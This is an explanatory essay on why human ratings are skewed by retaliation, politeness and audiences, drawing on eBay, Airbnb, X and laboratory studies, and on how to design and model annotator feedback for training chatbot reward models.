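Until 2007, the buyer and seller in each eBay deal could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay posted each rating immediately. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 deals from 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left feedback about 70% of the time. Both left it in 64% of deals, compared with the 49% expected if they had decided independently.

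Many sellers seem to have waited for the buyer's rating before giving their own. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. Sellers who gave a negative rating after receiving one typically did so within a day. Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of the deals with two ratings, but the threat of it probably kept many unhappy buyers quiet. Two-thirds of rated users had a perfect record, although Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of deals.

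Bolton and colleagues tested two remedies in a laboratory market with 192 students. One hid the ratings that buyer and seller gave each other until both had finished rating. The other kept the public ratings and added a second rating that only buyers could give and that sellers saw only as an average. Under eBay's existing rules, a seller with a feedback score of 10 (positive ratings minus negative ones) had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality. Under either remedy, the chance was about 80%, so the scores were more informative. But hiding the ratings reduced the share of trades that buyers rated from 80% to 68%, while adding the second rating reduced it only to 77%.

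eBay introduced the private rating in 2007. Buyers scored sellers from 1 to 5 on matters such as the accuracy of the description, and eBay published only averages, after a seller had at least ten scores. The same buyer could now rate the same deal both publicly and privately. About 15% of the buyers who gave the lowest private score gave a positive public rating, as did 30% of those whose private scores averaged 2. They had good reason to be careful. Sellers retaliated against 47% of negative public ratings, but against only 0.4% of positive public ratings that came with the lowest private score.

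A chatbot can't give its user a bad rating in return, but a supervisor can punish an annotator. The lesson from eBay therefore applies to supervisors, who should see only averages over many annotators.

Some raters withhold criticism out of kindness rather than fear. Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, describe how public ratings on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, rose from 2005 to 2014, when 80.7% were between 4.75 and 5 stars. Clients felt bad about giving a low rating because it could mean less work for the freelancer. Private feedback, which did much less harm, did not rise in the same way.

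### Revealing reviews at the same time

If two people rating each other cannot see each other's ratings until both have finished, neither can base their rating on the other's. RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, switched to this system in 2005. According to Bolton and colleagues, the correlation between the two sides' ratings then fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating did not change significantly.

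Airbnb tested the idea in a randomized experiment in May and June 2014. Some guests and hosts could still read each other's reviews immediately. For others, Airbnb hid the reviews until both sides had submitted theirs or until two weeks after checkout (Boston University, *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*). *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports that hiding reviews lowered the share of guests' ratings that were five stars from 74% to 73% and raised the share of guests' reviews with negative text from 13% to 14%. One-star ratings from guests became 31% less common, which Holtz and Fradkin attribute to less retaliation.

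Hiding reviews also led people to write more, because they had to submit a review to find out what the other side had said. Guests were 39% more likely to respond within a day of their host's review, and hosts were 74% more likely to respond within a day of their guest's. An annotation company could use the same curiosity by showing annotators how others voted, but only after everyone has finished.

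These are small changes in how positive the ratings were. Nearly three-quarters of guests still gave five stars when retaliation was impossible. Most of them may have been happy, or they may have been reluctant to criticize a host who would eventually read the review. Changing when people see a rating prevents retaliation, but the rater still has an audience. Fradkin and colleagues also found no evidence that the more candid reviews improved the market.

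### When X hid likes

In June 2024, X (formerly Twitter) stopped showing users which posts other people had liked. According to Michigan Public's *X now hides your 'likes' from other users* (2024), its director of engineering had said that people avoided liking "edgy" posts to protect their public image. On the day of the change, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced a "massive increase" in likes.

*Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compares likes on 153,704 posts by 1,045 accounts, from eight weeks before likers' identities were hidden to four weeks after. If people had been avoiding likes that might embarrass them, likes should have risen more for politicians, extremists and OnlyFans creators than for singers, actors and gamers. The estimated difference was 1%, with a 95% interval from −2.3% to 4.4%.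 Likes on the risky accounts' posts also did not rise relative to reposts, which remained public.

Chuai and colleagues then asked 203 American users to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to like posts on various topics if their likes were public and if they were private. Privacy raised the average by 3 to 5 points for controversial topics such as abortion and immigration. It made no reliable difference for art or for charities that fight hunger, but raised the average for pop culture by almost 4 points. People who answer both versions of a question can guess what the researchers are looking for, so even these small differences may overstate the effect of privacy.

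Visibility may still matter despite this result. X hid likes from onlookers, but a post's author can still see who liked it. Many users may also have been unaware of the change, since 46% of survey respondents first heard of it from the survey. And the comparison between risky and safe accounts would miss any rise that affected both equally. Still, the result is a reason not to expect much from a privacy setting that few people notice and that lets the recipient see who responded.

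### Paying for more ratings

Payment can bring in people who would otherwise give no feedback. In another Airbnb experiment, the company took guests who had not written a review many days after their trip and offered a random half of them a $25 coupon for writing one. Holtz and Fradkin report that the offer raised the review rate by 70% and lowered the share of five-star reviews by eight percentage points.

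The reviews guests wrote for a coupon were harsher, but according to *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, they were probably less closely related to quality than the reviews guests wrote for nothing. People who write only for the coupon may not take much care. In *More Reviews May Not Help*, Fradkin and Holtz (2021) found that the extra reviews raised listings' bookings only temporarily, and that these bookings were for fewer nights on average. A company that pays users for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings should therefore check whether the new ratings predict anything, such as whether the user had to ask again, and not just whether they are less positive.

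### Bayesian truth serum

Airbnb's coupon rewarded any review, whatever it said. Paying only for honest ones is harder, because nobody can check an opinion. Drazen Prelec proposed a solution in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. The score is

score = ln(actual share of your answer / average predicted share of your answer) + Σ actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share)

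The average is geometric, and the sum runs over all the possible answers. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second is at most zero and rewards accurate predictions. (Prelec lets the designer give the second part more or less weight.)

Suppose 60% of annotators choose a warm answer, A, and 40% choose a plain answer, B. Those who prefer A had predicted that 80% would choose A, and those who prefer B had predicted that 65% would choose A. The geometric averages of the predictions are 74% for A and 25% for B.

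| Annotator's choice | Score for the choice | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.205 | −0.105 | −0.31 |
| B | 0.469 | −0.005 | 0.46 |

The method works because people treat their own taste as evidence about other people's. An annotator who prefers B expects 35% of people to agree with her, and she knows that those who prefer A will predict a lower share for B. She therefore expects B's actual share to exceed the average prediction, which makes B her best choice. An annotator who prefers A likewise expects A's share to exceed its average prediction, though in this example it does not.

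Prelec's proof assumes that there are many respondents, that they start from the same beliefs about the population, that everyone else is honest and that each person wants only a high score. The last assumption fails for someone who cares how her answer looks. If the annotator who prefers B is right that 35% agree with her, she will gain about 0.36 points by choosing B and lose about 0.14 by choosing A. At 20 cents a point, she earns 10 cents more by answering honestly. If she would pay more than that to avoid looking cold, she will choose A. The company could pay more per point, but it doesn't know how much would outweigh her embarrassment.

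Once she suspects that other annotators are also choosing A out of courtesy, the assumption that everyone else is honest also fails. She was cautious because her answer could be traced to her, and a bonus for honesty can make it more traceable, since someone has to link the answer to her in order to pay her.

### Peer prediction

In Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's peer prediction method (2005), people give only ratings, not predictions. A program uses one person's rating to forecast another's and pays the first person according to the forecast's accuracy. This requires advance information about how people's opinions are related, which the truth serum does not need.

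For example, suppose the next rater has an 80% chance of thinking a chatbot's answer is good if you do, and a 40% chance if you think it is bad. The program turns your "good" into a forecast of 80% and your "bad" into one of 40%. It pays you $1 minus the square of the forecast's error. If you think the answer is bad and say so, you can expect 76 cents. If you say "good" instead, you can expect 60 cents. You therefore earn more on average by rating honestly, as long as the other rater is honest.

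If everyone else always says "good", though, you earn 96 cents for saying "good" and 64 cents for saying "bad", whatever you think. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because nobody gains by leaving it and the ratings contain no information about the answers. In this example it also pays more than honesty, which earns about 81 cents on average. Polite raters can reach it without conspiring, since they were already inclined to say "good".

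As a remedy, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed paying people for agreeing about the same item and subtracting how often they agree about unrelated ones. Someone who always says "good" then earns nothing. But the scheme still pays annotators who all favor whichever answer apologizes more nicely, because they agree on particular pairs of answers just as people with a shared honest opinion would. Bolton and colleagues similarly note that the original method guarantees honesty only if nothing else is distorting the feedback, and that it does not deal with raters who are returning favors or taking revenge.

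### Protecting RLHF from people who want to steer it

Some labelers may misreport their preferences to change the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models this mathematically by assuming each labeler has a personal score for every possible output and wants the finished model to do well by that score. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can expect a better model by misreporting, whatever the others do.

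Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two recent methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. For one of them, they show that a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, make the resulting model almost as bad as possible. In their example, a labeler who disagrees strongly with everyone else gains enough influence to override them by pretending to care a great deal about a feature that doesn't matter to anybody.

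RLHF is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting their preferences. Any strategyproof form of RLHF can in the worst case give the group as little as 1/k of the benefit of the best model, where k is the number of labelers. The proof uses a theorem about voting, under which any strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, under an extra assumption about which outputs the model can produce. It estimates each labeler's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature and trains the model on a cautious estimate of the result. Suppose five labelers value warmth at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last one claims 50, the average jumps from 3 to 12 but the median stays at 3. Labelers can gain less by lying as the company collects more comparisons from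 each of them.

The median does not help when everyone shades their answers in the same direction. If all five labelers add 1 to look good, the median rises from 3 to 4. The strategyproofness guarantee doesn't apply to them either, because Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labelers care only about the finished model. A labeler who wants to look kind benefits as soon as somebody sees her vote, so she would have the same reason to choose the warm answer even if she knew the company would throw her votes away. Strategyproof training defends against activists and people who exaggerate to teach the AI, but the company has to address self-presentation when it collects the votes.

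### What privacy costs

Privacy also protects people who cheat or don't bother to read. In Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), people reported the results of coin tosses for money, and those who reported to a machine cheated about three times as much as those who reported to a person. Giving the machine human features made no difference. The online workers who marked cells in images were also less accurate when they knew nobody would check their work.

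So the company needs some way to hold annotators accountable. Lerner and Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think more carefully and self-critically when they know beforehand that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When people know the audience's views, they tend to adopt them. A supervisor who praises warm answers and then reads everyone's votes could therefore push annotators toward warm answers. A reviewer who has expressed no preference would be better, and should ask annotators how they reached their decisions rather than which answers they chose.

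Answers with definite errors are also useful here, because someone can check whether a named annotator caught the errors without learning which style of answer that annotator likes.

### A choice for one project

A hypothetical company hires 100 annotators to compare 200 pairs of chatbot answers each. Its supervisors are known to like warm answers, and in a pilot the annotators chose the warmer answer more often when their names were attached to their choices. I would recommend the following arrangement.

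| Choice | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | An outside firm, on its own website | Neither the chatbot nor the supervisor is asking |
| Who can see votes | Supervisors see totals for at least ten annotators | eBay sellers rarely retaliated when buyers criticized them only in the private ratings |
| Whether votes are traceable | The firm uses codes and deletes the list of names after paying | It can remove careless work without giving the company names |
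| When results appear | After all 100 have finished | Nobody can copy or answer another person's vote |
| What votes earn | A flat fee, plus a bonus for spotting definite errors | Agreeing with the majority or the supervisor earns nothing |

The bonus depends on 20 check pairs mixed in with the rest. In each, one answer contains a definite error, and the two answers are equally warm, so courtesy does not favor either. An annotator passes by choosing the correct answer in at least 15 pairs. A careful reader with a 90% chance of getting each pair right has about a 1% chance of failing, while someone who clicks at random has about a 2% chance of passing. With ten check pairs and a pass mark of seven, a random clicker would have a 17% chance of passing.

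The outside firm is also an audience, since it decides who gets more work. Its staff should therefore see only whether an annotator passed the checks. The instructions should tell annotators this and explain that the checks concern facts, since annotators may otherwise think the firm is grading their taste.

I would leave out the truth serum. Annotators would have to predict other people's votes on every pair, and the company would have to score each annotator's opinions to pay the bonus. Strategyproof training is also unnecessary unless the company has reason to think some annotators want to push the model in a particular direction.

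The company should also test whether the arrangement works. It could keep the old system for a random half of the annotators, but if each person's votes were as correlated as in the earlier example (ρ = 0.1), it could reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more in how often the warm answer wins. Having every annotator work under both systems, in random order, would be better because differences in personal taste would cancel out. If the warm answer wins less often in private and annotators still catch as many errors, the company should keep the new system. If they catch fewer errors, it needs more check pairs or a larger bonus.

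An annotator who is kind to the chatbot itself will probably choose the warm answer just as often under either system. To correct for that, the company would have to estimate how much her courtesy affects her choices.

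## How to model feedback as a message to an audience

To estimate how much courtesy affects an annotator's choices, a company needs a model of how she makes them. In the simplest model, she picks the option she likes best but sometimes makes a mistake. Researchers have extended this model to people who are teaching, being kind or trying to look good, and each extension changes what a learner should conclude from the same feedback.

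### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice. The learner has to know which options the person had and which AI behavior each option stands for. The more the person likes that behavior, the more likely she is to choose the option:

P(option) = exp(β × score of that option) / sum of exp(β × score) over all options

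Here β measures how reliably she picks the best option. If three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, she picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If β is 0 she picks at random, and if β is 3 she picks the best one 95% of the time. With two options and a β of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by assuming only that people fall short of the best option by some average amount. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this assumption, the formula describes the one that adds the least further information. The formula is a reasonable model of mistakes we know nothing about, but politeness shifts people's choices in a predictable direction.

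Most of their examples involve robots. The table adapts some of them to chatbots.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Answer A or answer B | The answers themselves |
| Correction | Keep the answer or rewrite it | The original and the rewritten answer |
| Thumbs | Up or down | The answer the person got and the one she expected |
| Switching a robot off | Press the button or do nothing | The robot stops where it is or carries on |

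The row for thumbs reflects experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner based on whether it did better or worse than they expected. If an answer is worth 2 and the user expected 1, she gives it a thumbs-up 73% of the time. If better chatbots later lead her to expect 3, she gives the same answer a thumbs-up only 27% of the time.

Modeling ratings from 1 to 5 requires a small change. We have to assume that the annotator prefers the number closest to her opinion of the answer, because an annotator who chose the number that stands for the best answer would always press 5. This assumption already makes the rating a message about the answer.

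Not reacting is also a choice, like leaving a robot's off button alone. Jeon and colleagues note that their model could include the person's effort, and a model of chatbot feedback has to include it. Users of the programming assistant Cider Chat rated 0.6% of turns. With β at 1, reacting was worth about 5 points less to a typical user than not reacting, since ln(0.006/0.994) is −5.1. Because reactions are so rare, a learner can infer very little from silence. If 1% of users react to a good answer and 0.2% to a bad one, a learner that starts at even odds should give an unrated answer a 49.8% chance of being good.

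The kind of feedback people choose can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot's path or switch it off. When every possible correction led through lava, her best option was to switch it off, and a robot that took into account her choice not to correct it became more certain that lava was bad. But when the simulated person chose a kind of feedback without considering which was best, a robot that assumed she had considered this drew badly wrong conclusions. A chatbot user who presses thumbs-down without writing a correction may think the answer is beyond repair, or she may be in a hurry.

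Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. This assumes that the pieces are independent once we know what the person wants. Politeness breaks that assumption, because a user may both press thumbs-up and type "thanks" to be polite, and a learner would count that one motive as two pieces of evidence.

### Praise as instruction

A woman wants her dog Fido to walk along a path into the house, so she gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. If Fido takes each biscuit as a sign that he is doing the right thing, he will go in. If he just wants as many biscuits as possible, he will walk back and forth on the path forever. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used this difference to find out which kind of dog people think they are teaching.

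In their first experiment, 39 people responded to 24 separate moves by cartoon dogs, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also judged whether a dog would welcome mixed sequences, such as two scoldings followed by three praises. By their own judgments, 36 of the 39 gave feedback that a reward-seeking dog could exploit by going in circles.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people stop rewarding steps along the path once a dog exploits those rewards. They had 180 people train dogs that learned from the feedback. Some dogs maximized reward, while others treated feedback as evidence of what the trainer wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably went into the house. People did not reduce the rewards for steps along the path when a dog was exploiting them. A repeat with another 180 people gave similar results.

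In another experiment, 41 people trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve. They gave smaller rewards for the same correct step as the days passed. A learner that treated each reward as a measure of the step's value would infer that the step had become less valuable, but the trainers probably just thought the dog needed less encouragement.

People also signaled in different ways. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. So even a learner that treats feedback as teaching can misread it if it assumes everyone teaches the same way.

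### When assuming a teacher backfires

A learner can draw stronger conclusions from a person who is teaching, but those conclusions may be wrong if the person isn't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that knows pavement is always allowed and learns, by watching a person walk, whether grass is allowed too. If it is, a person who is just going somewhere takes the grass half the time, while a teacher always takes it to show the robot that it's allowed.

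Suppose the person takes the pavement, and the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed. If it reads her choice literally, it lowers that probability to one in three. If it assumes she is teaching, it rules grass out, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If she wasn't teaching, the robot may have ruled it out wrongly.

Milli and Dragan prove that one of the two possible mistakes is never better than the other. When the person and the learner both benefit from the learner doing well, the results rank as follows, from best to worst:

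teacher read as a teacher ≥ teacher read literally ≥ literal person read literally ≥ literal person read as a teacher

The proof has three steps. A learner designed for teachers does at least as well with a teacher as any other learner does. A teacher chooses her actions to help a literal learner, so that learner does at least as well with her as with someone who isn't teaching. And a learner designed for literal people does at least as well with them as any other learner does.

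They then tested the ranking on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of colored tiles, some of which cost points. Some participants were only collecting points, while others knew that a learner would watch them. As the proof predicts, a program did worse when it interpreted the first group's moves as teaching than when it interpreted the second group's moves literally. Surprisingly, the literal interpretation worked slightly better than the teaching one even for people who were trying to teach, though the difference could have been due to chance.

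One reason is that people differ. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the program that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the literal program's accuracy hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways. Walking across tiles differs greatly from rating answers, but the result is a reason not to assume that every thumbs-up is meant to teach.

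### Four levels of a polite remark

Unlike teachers, polite people sometimes don't want the listener to know the truth, so a model of politeness has to include other goals. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built such a model from a standard model of language in which speakers choose their words by predicting what listeners will infer. Jeon and colleagues show that their own formula becomes that standard model when the feedback is a verbal instruction.

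In Yoon and colleagues' main example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann privately rates it from zero to three hearts. She can say that it was or wasn't terrible, bad, good or amazing. The model has four levels of reasoning, each about the one before.

The literal listener takes words at face value. If L(w, s) is how well remark w fits a poem that deserves s hearts, he believes

P₀(s | w) ∝ L(w, s) × P(s)

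where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(s) is what he believed beforehand. Yoon and colleagues assumed that he starts with no idea how good the poem is, and they asked 51 other people what the remarks literally mean.

The simple speaker wants to inform this listener and make him feel good. For her, the value of a remark is

φ × ln P₀(s | w) + (1 − φ) × hearts the listener will expect − C(w)

The first term is high when the listener is likely to guess the truth. The cost C(w) grows with the number of words. The speaker cares only about informing the listener when φ is 1, and only about being kind when φ is 0. She usually picks the most valuable remark but sometimes picks a less valuable one, as in Jeon and colleagues' formula.

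The listener who infers motives knows that speakers balance these goals, so he works out the quality of the poem and the speaker's motives together:

P₁(s, φ | w) ∝ P(a simple speaker says w | s, φ) × P(s) × P(φ)

If he hears "amazing", the poem may be wonderful or Ann may be trying to be kind, but "terrible" probably means that the poem is terrible and that she isn't.

The speaker who anticipates that inference cares about what Bob will conclude about her as well as about the poem. The total utility of a remark is

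U(w) = a × ln P₁(s | w) + b × hearts Bob will expect + c × ln P₁(φ* | w) − C(w)

The weights a, b and c measure how much she cares about informing Bob, pleasing him and making the right impression. The third term is her presentational utility, and φ* is the balance of honesty and kindness she wants Bob to see in her. She gushes if she wants to look kind. If she wants to look honest, she is harsher than an honest person would be, because nobody can mistake "terrible" for kindness. If she wants to look both honest and kind about a terrible poem, she says "It wasn't terrible".

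Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people, who each read 12 scenarios like this one. The scenarios covered every combination of four levels of quality and three goals for the speaker (to be informative, kind or both). Participants chose what the speaker would say from the eight remarks. As predicted, they chose more remarks with "wasn't" for bad work when the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind.

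The researchers then compared versions of the model with some of the terms removed. The Bayes factor in the table compares how probable the data are under each version, averaged over all the settings that version allows. This averaging penalizes versions with extra flexibility.

| Terms in the model | Variance explained | Log Bayes factor against the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, social and presentational | 97% | – |
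| Informational and presentational | 96% | −11 |
| Informational and social | 92% | −25 |
| Informational only | 83% | −275 |
| Social and presentational | 23% | −864 |

A log Bayes factor of −11 means that the full model made the data at least 50,000 times as probable. The difference in variance explained is tiny because most versions of the model predicted the easy cases. Only the full model predicted that people would strongly prefer "not terrible" and "not bad" for work that deserved no hearts when the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind.

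The fitted presentational weight was between 0.44 and 0.62 for all three goals, although nobody had told participants to care how the speaker looked. The model measures kindness in hearts and the other two goals in logarithms of probability, so a weight near one half doesn't mean that presentation was half of people's motivation. Participants also chose words for a fictional speaker, and they may be more or less tactful when they speak for themselves.

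Ratings of a chatbot differ from Ann's remark in two ways that matter for the model. First, Bob is both the person whose feelings are at stake and the person who judges Ann, whereas an annotator may be trying to be kind to the chatbot and to impress a supervisor. The model therefore needs separate audiences for her social and presentational terms. Second, a choice between thumbs up and thumbs down leaves no way to say "not terrible". A user who wants to be both honest and kind can compromise in a written comment but not in such a rating, so comments may show a conflict between these aims that is not visible in the ratings.

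### People who are already trusted

In Yoon and colleagues' model, Bob starts every scenario with the same open mind about Ann. *Taking others for granted* (Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg, 2025) accounts for what the observer already believes. In its model, a person values an action for what she gains and what the other person gains, minus a penalty for the distance between what the observer will believe about her and what she wants him to believe. This distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

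The model predicts that people will try less hard to look good to someone who already thinks well of them or whose mind they can't change. In the experiment, 99 people played a courier on the way to a work meeting. A cartoon character had asked them to deliver something to a friend. They could take a slow road that proved to the character that they had made the delivery, a fast road that revealed they hadn't, or a third road that left the character unsure.

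Participants made the delivery about 50% of the time for a character who trusted them, compared with 79% for a neutral character and 77% for a distrustful one. They made it 79% of the time for characters who changed their minds easily and 63% of the time for characters who never did. The full model explained 62% of the variance in participants' choices, compared with 25% for a version without the presentational term. However, the full model fitted about half the participants well (76%) and the other half badly (22%).

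The result for trusting characters may be partly an artifact. According to Btesh and colleagues' formula, a refusal left the character's trust unchanged instead of lowering it. Participants saw these reactions while practicing, so they may have learned that a happy character stays happy whatever they do, which is less true of real supervisors.

If the prediction holds for annotation, the audience effect should be largest for new annotators, because their supervisors are still forming opinions of them. A correction with a single fixed weight would then overcorrect the votes of experienced annotators and undercorrect those of new ones. A company could check this by repeating the visibility experiment with the same annotators after a few months.

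### A thumbs-up from an honest or a polite rater

An invented example shows how the listener who infers motives would read a thumbs-up. Half of a chatbot's answers are good and half are bad. An honest rater occasionally makes mistakes, and a polite rater gives both kinds of answer more thumbs-ups than the honest rater does.

| | Honest rater | Polite rater |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-ups for good answers | 80% | 90% |
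| Thumbs-ups for bad answers | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that an answer is good after a thumbs-up | .80 | .60 |
| Chance that an answer is good after a thumbs-down | .20 | .20 |

Suppose the polite rater sees 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. She gives a thumbs-up to 90 good answers and 60 bad ones, so 60% of her thumbs-ups are for good answers. She gives a thumbs-down to the other 10 good answers and 40 bad ones, so 20% of her thumbs-downs are for good answers. The honest rater gives a thumbs-down to 20 good answers and 80 bad ones, which is also 20%. A thumbs-down means the same from both raters because politeness halves the number of thumbs-downs for good and bad answers alike. If politeness reduced thumbs-downs by a larger proportion for bad answers than for good ones, the polite rater's thumbs-down would be weaker evidence too.

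If the learner thinks a new rater is equally likely to be honest or polite, a thumbs-up means the answer has a 68% chance of being good. A thumbs-up also raises the chance that the rater is polite from 50% to 60%, and a thumbs-down lowers it to 33%.

With more ratings, the learner can be much surer whether a rater is polite or honest. If a rater gives 15 thumbs-ups in 20 ratings, the odds are about 14 to 1 that she is polite. But this calculation assumes that half the answers are good. An honest rater would also average 15 thumbs-ups in 20 if about 92% of the answers were good, so the learner can't determine from the ratings alone whether the rater is polite or most of the answers are good.

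The company can tell whether a user is polite or honest by having her rate answers whose quality it already knows. If she gives a thumbs-up to six of ten answers it knows are bad, the odds are about 46 to 1 that she is polite. If she gives only two, the odds are about 28 to 1 that she is honest. This works as long as she rates the known bad answers the way she rates the rest. She may not if their faults are different, since someone who readily corrects wrong dates may still be too kind about dull writing.

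### An audience term for comparisons

For comparisons, we can add the audience to the Bradley-Terry formula directly:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (r(A) − r(B)) + v × (s(A) − s(B))

As before, r is the score of an answer. s is how good choosing that answer makes the annotator look, and v, the visibility weight, is how much looking good affects her vote. If v is 0, or if both choices make her look equally good, the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

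This formula is an illustration modeled on Yoon and colleagues' presentational term. In *Inside you are many wolves*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted the polite-speech model to language models' comments on someone's disappointing cake or poem. They found that reasoning models put more weight on being informative than on being kind. They measured the AI's own tact and did not train a reward model that corrects for the tact of human raters.

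Suppose a company randomly chooses which votes a supervisor can see. Answer A, the warmer of two answers, wins 60% of private votes and 73% of visible ones. The log odds are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 for private votes and ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99 for visible votes. The difference, about 0.59, is the audience effect that visibility adds. With 1,000 votes from different people in each condition, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.19.

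Even the private gap of 0.41 may include the effect of an imagined audience. The table shows what the private vote would mean if that audience had some fraction of the supervisor's influence.

| Influence in private, compared with public | Gap in score between A and B | Share who would choose A with no audience at all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 60% |
| 30% | 0.15 | 54% |
| 41% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | −0.18 | 45% |

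If the imagined audience has more than about 41% of the supervisor's influence, annotators actually prefer B, even though A wins both votes. A third condition, in which only an outside firm sees the votes, would show whether the effect shrinks as fewer people can see them. But the company would still have to guess how much influence the imagined audience has in the most private condition.

The figure of 0.59 also doesn't show how annotators differ. The same totals would appear if about a third of the annotators who choose B in private switched to A in public and everyone else voted as before. The company can measure these differences by having each annotator vote on many similar pairs under both conditions.

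To use the formula in a reward model, developers could train a network to return both r and s for each answer. If they assume that private votes have no audience, they would fit those votes with r alone and the visible votes with r + s. A would get 66.5% of an even mix of private and visible votes, and a reward model without s would learn a gap of 0.69 instead of 0.41. Here too, votes have to be made private or visible at random.

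### Why votes alone can't reveal motives

The trouble with the imagined audience is an example of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an explanation of behavior into what a person wants and how she turns wants into actions. They prove that any set of wants is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable account of how the person acts. Suppose an annotator always picks the warmer answer. All of these explanations predict her votes perfectly:

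| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Warm answers | She picks what she likes |
| Plain answers | She picks what makes her look kind |
| Plain answers | She always picks what she likes least |
| Nothing in particular | She picks warm answers regardless |

More votes can't help, because the proof already assumes that the learner has complete data on what she would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, a learner that acts on one of these explanations might do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

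When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. "She picks warm answers regardless" takes hardly more space than a description of her behavior, while a realistic account of her wants and weaknesses takes much more. Any explanation also stays almost as simple if we reverse both parts, so that she wants the opposite and always acts against her wants.

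Their argument that realistic explanations are more complex is informal, and the results hold only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. But they don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which don't come from observing behavior alone. A learner also needs such assumptions, and additional data can make them weaker and easier to defend.

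| Additional data | What it helps to estimate | What the learner must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Votes with randomly assigned visibility | How much the audience effect changes | Visibility doesn't change what annotators think of the answers |
| Answers of known quality | How generous a rater is | She treats these answers like the others |
| A random change in what supervisors seem to want | Which way annotators bend | They notice the change and believe it |
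| What users do with an answer afterwards | Whether it was useful to them | They aren't using it for show |

For the man who gave a thumbs-up to a stiff letter, applying the last row would mean checking whether he sent it. He is unlikely to have sent it just to be polite to a chatbot, but he may have sent it only because he was short of time.

Even a perfect visibility experiment depends on such an assumption. The company assumes that private votes are more sincere, so it reads the difference between 60% and 73% as an audience effect. The same votes also fit the opposite assumption, that annotators are careless in private and reveal their real values when they have to answer for their choices.

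### What a wrong audience model costs

Milli and Dragan's ranking may not justify taking all feedback literally when in doubt, because one step of their proof requires the person's extra motive to help a literal learner. A teacher's motive helps such a learner, but a polite person's may not. In the thumbs example, a learner that treats a polite rater as honest estimates .80 after a thumbs-up instead of .60, and one that treats an honest rater as polite estimates .60 instead of .80. The errors are the same size, but the first occurs one and a half times as often, because polite raters give thumbs-ups to 75% of answers and honest raters to only 50%.

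Correcting for an audience that isn't there can also reverse a sincere result. Suppose the company applies the 0.59 correction it measured to votes from freelancers who have no supervisor to impress. If 60% of them sincerely prefer A, the correction turns this into 45%, and B wins. When there is a real audience, a 45% private preference for A can appear as a 60% public vote, and A wins if the company doesn't correct for it. The company can't tell from the 60% figure alone whether a correction is needed, so it should measure the effect for each group of annotators instead of borrowing an estimate from another group.

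A model that predicts feedback well can still be worse at inferring quality. Milli and Dragan prove this with an example, restated here with thumbs ratings. A company has checked nine answers. Of the three bad ones, two got a thumbs-down and one got no reaction. Of the six good ones, four got a thumbs-up and two got no reaction. One model of users matches these rates exactly. Another matches the rates for bad answers but wrongly puts the no-reaction rate for good answers at two-thirds. If both models start with a 50% chance that any answer is good, the accurate one gives an unrated answer a 50% chance of being good. The inaccurate one gives it 67%, which happens to be correct, since two of the three unrated answers are good.

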